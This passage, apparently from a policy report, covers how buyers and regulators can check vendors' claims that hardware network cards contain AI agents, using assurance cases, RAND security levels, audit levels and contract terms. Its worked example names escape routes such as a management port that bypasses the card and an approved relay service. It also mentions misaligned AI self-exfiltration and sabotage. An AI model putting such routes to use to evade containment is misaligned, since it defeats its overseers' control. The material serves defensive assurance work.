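The following month, the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photographs or videos could not fool the software. The settlement requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about the software's accuracy or its ability to detect such tricks.

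Both companies had claimed that something would never happen, and containment vendors make the same kind of claim. The cases suggest that a vendor could face action if it advertised that no agent can escape but had only a few tests to support this. A vague promise of "secure AI" would be harder to challenge than a statement that a card stops every escape within milliseconds. But the FTC doesn't approve claims in advance. It chooses which cases to bring, usually after customers have bought the product.

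### Claims that nobody has to check

As of December 2026, the EU and US rules described here leave several of the strongest containment claims without a required outside check:

| Claim | Nearest rule | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agent can get past the card | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Attempts by a capable agent that has weeks to try |
| The monitor detects agents that misbehave | AI Act, if the monitor itself is high-risk | The detection rate, and whether it holds for new models |
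| The server's attestation can be trusted even if its owner is hostile | Class I rules for processors | Physical attacks by the owner, unless the vendor sells the hardware as tamper-resistant |
| The complete system contains the agent | Rules for each component and the vendor's own assessment of the server | How the components work together under the customer's settings |

New standards could close some of these gaps, for example by requiring evaluators to treat the AI agent as an attacker. Until then, the vendor can largely decide how seriously to test for that threat.

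The gap is wider for companies that build their own containment. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the market, so a laboratory that designs a containment system only for its own models generally falls outside it. The AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models still applies in the EU, but it doesn't require an outside test of the containment hardware.

Private buyers can fill part of the gap by contract. They can make the vendor's claim a term of the sale, naming the adversary and configuration it covers, and require access to the evaluation report. They can also reserve the right to cancel if an independent test shows the claim is false. Evolv's school customers got a right to cancel only after the FTC intervened.

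## Matching the evidence to the claim

A buyer may collect a certificate for a card's start-up code, a clean test record and a signed attestation, and still not know whether an agent can escape containment. Each item supports part of the vendor's claim, and someone has to check that together they support all of it. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) gives the usual definition, a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will work as intended in a defined environment.

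### How an assurance case works

An assurance case breaks a top claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) lists test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as typical evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the smaller claims in an argument to guarantee the larger one, not just make it likely. Suppose a vendor argues that a server is contained because the card filters both of its network ports. The vendor also needs evidence for another claim, that the server has only two ports. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side condition.

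They also want authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A recorded escape would be a defeater because it contradicts the claim. So would the discovery that the vendor tested the wrong firmware, because the evidence would no longer support the claim.

Evidence is strong if it would be likely were the claim true and unlikely were it false. One measure of this, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

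(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose a card without serious flaws always passes the vendor's own test, but a seriously flawed card also passes 80% of the time. Dividing the difference between these pass rates by their sum gives a pass a score of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. If a good card would always pass an attack by outside experts, but a flawed card would pass only 10% of the time, a pass scores 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Nobody knows these percentages exactly, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high". But buyers and regulators can quickly spot weak evidence by asking how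 often a bad product would pass the same test.

Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the claim a defeater concerns and every claim above it count as unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater or changes the system or the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater and the assumptions behind them, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make a case look rigorous.

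The vendor usually writes the case for its own product, so it tends to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion. A buyer could pay a security firm to write one arguing that the agent can get out.

Britain already uses this approach for ordinary security products. *Making principles based assurance a reality*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes assessments built from claims, arguments and evidence. The vendor writes its security claims with NCSC guidance, and an approved test facility checks them and documents the risks for customers. GRC Solutions, one of these facilities, says it has completed the first evaluation. However, NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) leaves a product's hardware attack surface to a separate assessment, which vendors facing an elevated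 threat should consider. A buyer of a containment card would need that assessment too.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for companies that develop advanced AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND interviewed 32 experts and described a benchmark system for each level, which includes the measures from the levels below it.

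| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights; an elite outside team that attacks the system with access to its design and code; two independent layers of security |
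| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

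*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed draft requirements for the top level of the scale, which RAND had considered unachievable in 2024. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to protect research ideas, which somebody can give away in a short conversation.

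### Four levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how thoroughly an outside auditor examined an AI company and how little the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
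| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to systems, internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in systems the auditor didn't sample | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

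The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026, and AAL-3 as at least very difficult.

### Why neither scale certifies a containment product

Both scales describe an organisation, while a containment claim is about a product. A company could install an excellent card and remain at SL1 because its staff share passwords, and a company at SL4 could buy a poor card and rely on its other layers.

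RAND's levels also address theft of weights, which is a different problem from an agent acting outside its limits. Suppose a card limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. Copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, long enough for somebody to notice. But at the same rate, an agent could send a stolen password or a harmful command in a fraction of a second. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned AI might try to copy itself out or sabotage research, but leave measures specific to that threat to later versions of their draft.

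An auditor working at AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply chain, but a buyer of a containment card wants somebody to check both.

The scales are still useful as vocabulary. A vendor could say that its card resists the attackers in RAND's SL3 and that the evaluator had access comparable to AAL-2. A buyer would learn far more from this than from "enterprise-grade security", provided the vendor also explained how it had compared an AI agent with RAND's human attackers.

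### A worked example

Suppose a vendor says its network card keeps an AI agent within approved connections, even on a compromised host. To make this testable, the vendor has to state the property, adversary, boundary, configuration and period. It might write:

"For 12 months, on firmware 3.2 with the supplied settings, the card blocks all data sent from the server to any address not on the approved list, even if the agent has root on the host. We assume that nobody tampers with the machine and that its administrators are honest."

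The table splits this claim into six parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Who should produce it | What would refute it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary:** every route out of the server passes through the card | A map of all ports, wireless devices and management links; a check for outgoing data with the card disconnected | The server's maker draws the map; the buyer's security firm checks it | Any data that leaves while the card is disconnected | When anyone changes the server or its cabling |
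| **Enforcement:** the card blocks every unapproved connection, whatever the host sends | Attack tests by experts with root on the host and the card's source code; a proof of the filter's code, if one exists | A laboratory the buyer accepts | One unapproved connection | With new firmware, a much more capable agent, or after 12 months |
| **Updates and keys:** only authorised people can change the firmware or rules | Records of who holds the signing keys; tests with unsigned and outdated firmware | The vendor supplies the records; the laboratory runs the tests | The card accepts bad firmware, or somebody steals a key | When the key holders change or researchers find a flaw in the cryptographic library |
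| **Failure behaviour:** traffic stops if any part of the card fails | Tests that crash each program and interrupt the power, using the firmware customers receive | The laboratory; the buyer repeats a sample | Any traffic that passes unchecked during a failure or restart | With new firmware |
| **Physical custody:** nobody has opened, swapped or bypassed the card | Delivery records, seals, access logs and random inspections | The buyer, or an outside inspector if the buyer is the suspected adversary | A broken seal, a wrong serial number or an unexplained visit | At the next inspection date |
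| **Configuration in use:** the installed card runs the tested version, settings and rules | A signed status report over the management network | The card sends it; a separate system checks it | Any difference from the tested configuration | When the next report is due, for example after an hour |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The expiry dates in the table apply the same rule to the card. For example, if the hourly status report doesn't arrive, the server could stop running agents until somebody finds out why.

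Suppose the buyer's security firm finds that the server's management controller has its own network port, which bypasses the card. The boundary sub-claim is now unsupported, and so is the top claim, even if the laboratory spent months attacking the filter without success. The buyer could disable the port and repeat the check. The vendor might reply that the port leads only to a closed internal network. If the buyer accepts this, it should record the assumption and reopen the question whenever that network changes.

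The argument also has the side condition that the six sub-claims cover every way the top claim could fail. A search for defeaters might show that they don't. For example, one approved address might belong to a service that forwards messages anywhere on the internet. The agent could then reach the outside world even though the card was working as described. The buyer would have to remove the service from the list or add a seventh sub-claim that no approved destination passes data on.

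Splitting a claim also shows how certain each part must be. If each of the six sub-claims is 95% likely, the chance that all six hold could be as low as 70% (1 − 6 × 0.05), and is about 74% if they are independent. To guarantee at least 95% for the whole claim, a buyer would need more than 99% for each part. Buyers should therefore spend their money on checking the weakest sub-claim, which may well be the physical custody of the card or its settings rather than the filter the vendor advertises.

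### From "can block" to "cannot be bypassed"

A modest claim needs much less than the full package. Each row below adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence to add |
|---|---|
| The card can block unapproved connections | A demonstration, which the buyer repeats |
| It blocks them on this server | The map of routes out and the report on the card's settings |
| It does so even if the agent has root on the host | Independent attack tests, failure tests and checks on updates |
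| It does so against a well-funded outside attacker | Reviews of source code and circuits, a proof of the filter's code, and strict control of suppliers and keys |
| It does so even if the machine's owner wants to release the agent | A tamper-proof enclosure, keys and rules outside the owner's control, and surprise inspections |
| It cannot be bypassed | No finite amount of evidence is enough |

A buyer's own staff could probably gather the evidence for the first two claims in a few days. The third needs outside specialists.

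Today's AI chips don't support the claim about a hostile owner, because their vendors exclude most physical attacks from the protection they offer. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes a public research programme to develop the sealed guarantee processor. It estimates that about $30 million over three years could take the technology far enough for industry to finish. The same person wrote the essay and the reports it relies on, so the estimate may be optimistic. Even if the estimate is right, the programme would produce a mature prototype, not a product that a regulator could order.

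"Cannot be bypassed" specifies no adversary, configuration or time limit, so any successful attack would refute it. Tests and proofs hold only under stated conditions, so they can't support a claim that broad. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee, even for AAL-4. A vendor should replace the phrase with the strongest claim in the table that its evidence supports.

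### What a buyer can get by contract

Buyers have the most influence before they sign. For features built into a chip, they have to ask even earlier, because the designer must include them before the design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues adapt purchasing terms from a catalogue of US government security controls, and many of them would suit a containment card. Four terms are especially useful:

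- **The full evaluation report.** The buyer should receive the laboratory's technical report, including failed tests and any weaknesses that the evaluators judged too hard to exploit. The vendor should agree to this before the evaluation starts, since it may need permission from the laboratory or the certification scheme.
- **Test access.** The buyer, or a firm it chooses, should be able to test sample cards before accepting the delivery and again after each major update. For AI chips, Thiergart and colleagues recommend checking that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The contract should also let the buyer share its findings with other customers once the vendor has had time to fix them.
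- **Notice of flaws.** The vendor should report any flaw that could affect containment within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, even if nobody has exploited it. Its own suppliers should accept the same duty. Otherwise a warning can stall partway down the supply chain, as it did for Estonia's identity cards.
- **Liability.** The vendor should pay for losses if the card fails to do what the contract says, including losses to outsiders whom the agent harms. A limit equal to the card's price would be almost worthless if an escape could cost millions.

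Buyers can also learn from what a vendor charges to accept liability. If a vendor would owe $10 million after an escape and thinks the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected cost is $10,000 a year. A vendor that demands $500,000 a year for this cover, or refuses to offer it, may be less confident in its containment than its advertising suggests. But a small company might refuse because a single payment would bankrupt it.

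A contract requires the vendor's agreement, and a buyer that needs scarce AI chips may have little bargaining power. Regulators can act without that agreement. For example, from December 2027, EU authorities will be able to demand internal test records and order recalls. But they can't check every installation, and action against a product won't necessarily compensate a buyer for its losses.

Contracts are also little help when the machine's owner is the adversary. The owner is the vendor's customer, so the two could agree to drop a test or ignore a warning. A regulator that wants to constrain the owner needs its own right to inspect the machines, and it should receive the status reports and notices of flaws directly.

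### Cost, delay, trade secrets and small vendors

The full package is expensive. If it costs $1 million, it adds $100 to the price of each card when the vendor sells 10,000 cards, but $5,000 when it sells 200. Buyers can justify the cost more easily if they match the claim to the possible damage. A company whose agent edits text on an isolated test network may need only the first two claims in the table. A laboratory that lets a highly capable agent search for software flaws needs much more, but the evidence may still cost little compared with the computers the agent runs on.

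Vendors can reasonably object that a long evaluation would delay useful protection. To reduce the delay, they can sell the card with a modest claim and strengthen the claim as evidence arrives. They can also reuse evidence. If an update changes only the program that displays the card's logs, the map of the server's ports is still valid, and the laboratory can concentrate on whether the change could affect the filter. This works only if the vendor can show that the parts are separate. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend starting the assurance case at the design stage, when missing evidence is still easy to supply.

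Vendors can limit who sees their source code to protect trade secrets, but they should still show it to some evaluators. Evaluators can work at the vendor's offices or on monitored computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only their conclusions. Software can sometimes help both sides keep secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did this using OpenMined's PySyft software with secure areas on NVIDIA chips, though only on small systems that weren't in production. IFP goes further and argues that hardware for verifying AI should have an open design, which is more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip.

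The objection about small vendors is harder to answer, because a thorough attack test costs about the same whatever the vendor's size. Some of the burden is only paperwork. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance* describes a vendor, Acubed IT, that had a technically strong product but had not documented its security in a form customers could assess. NCC Group sells such assessments, so it has an interest in presenting the case this way, but a public template for a containment case would probably help similar companies. Governments could also pay for shared test equipment.

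Buyers have a security reason to keep small vendors in the market. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using different suppliers for critical parts where possible, and their draft requires two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites. If only one company can afford the evidence, buyers lose the protection of having different suppliers. But small vendors should meet the same standard of proof as large ones, since an agent can escape through a small company's card just as easily. A vendor that can't afford the evidence for a strong claim should make a weaker one, and the buyer can use its card as a second barrier behind a product with stronger evidence.
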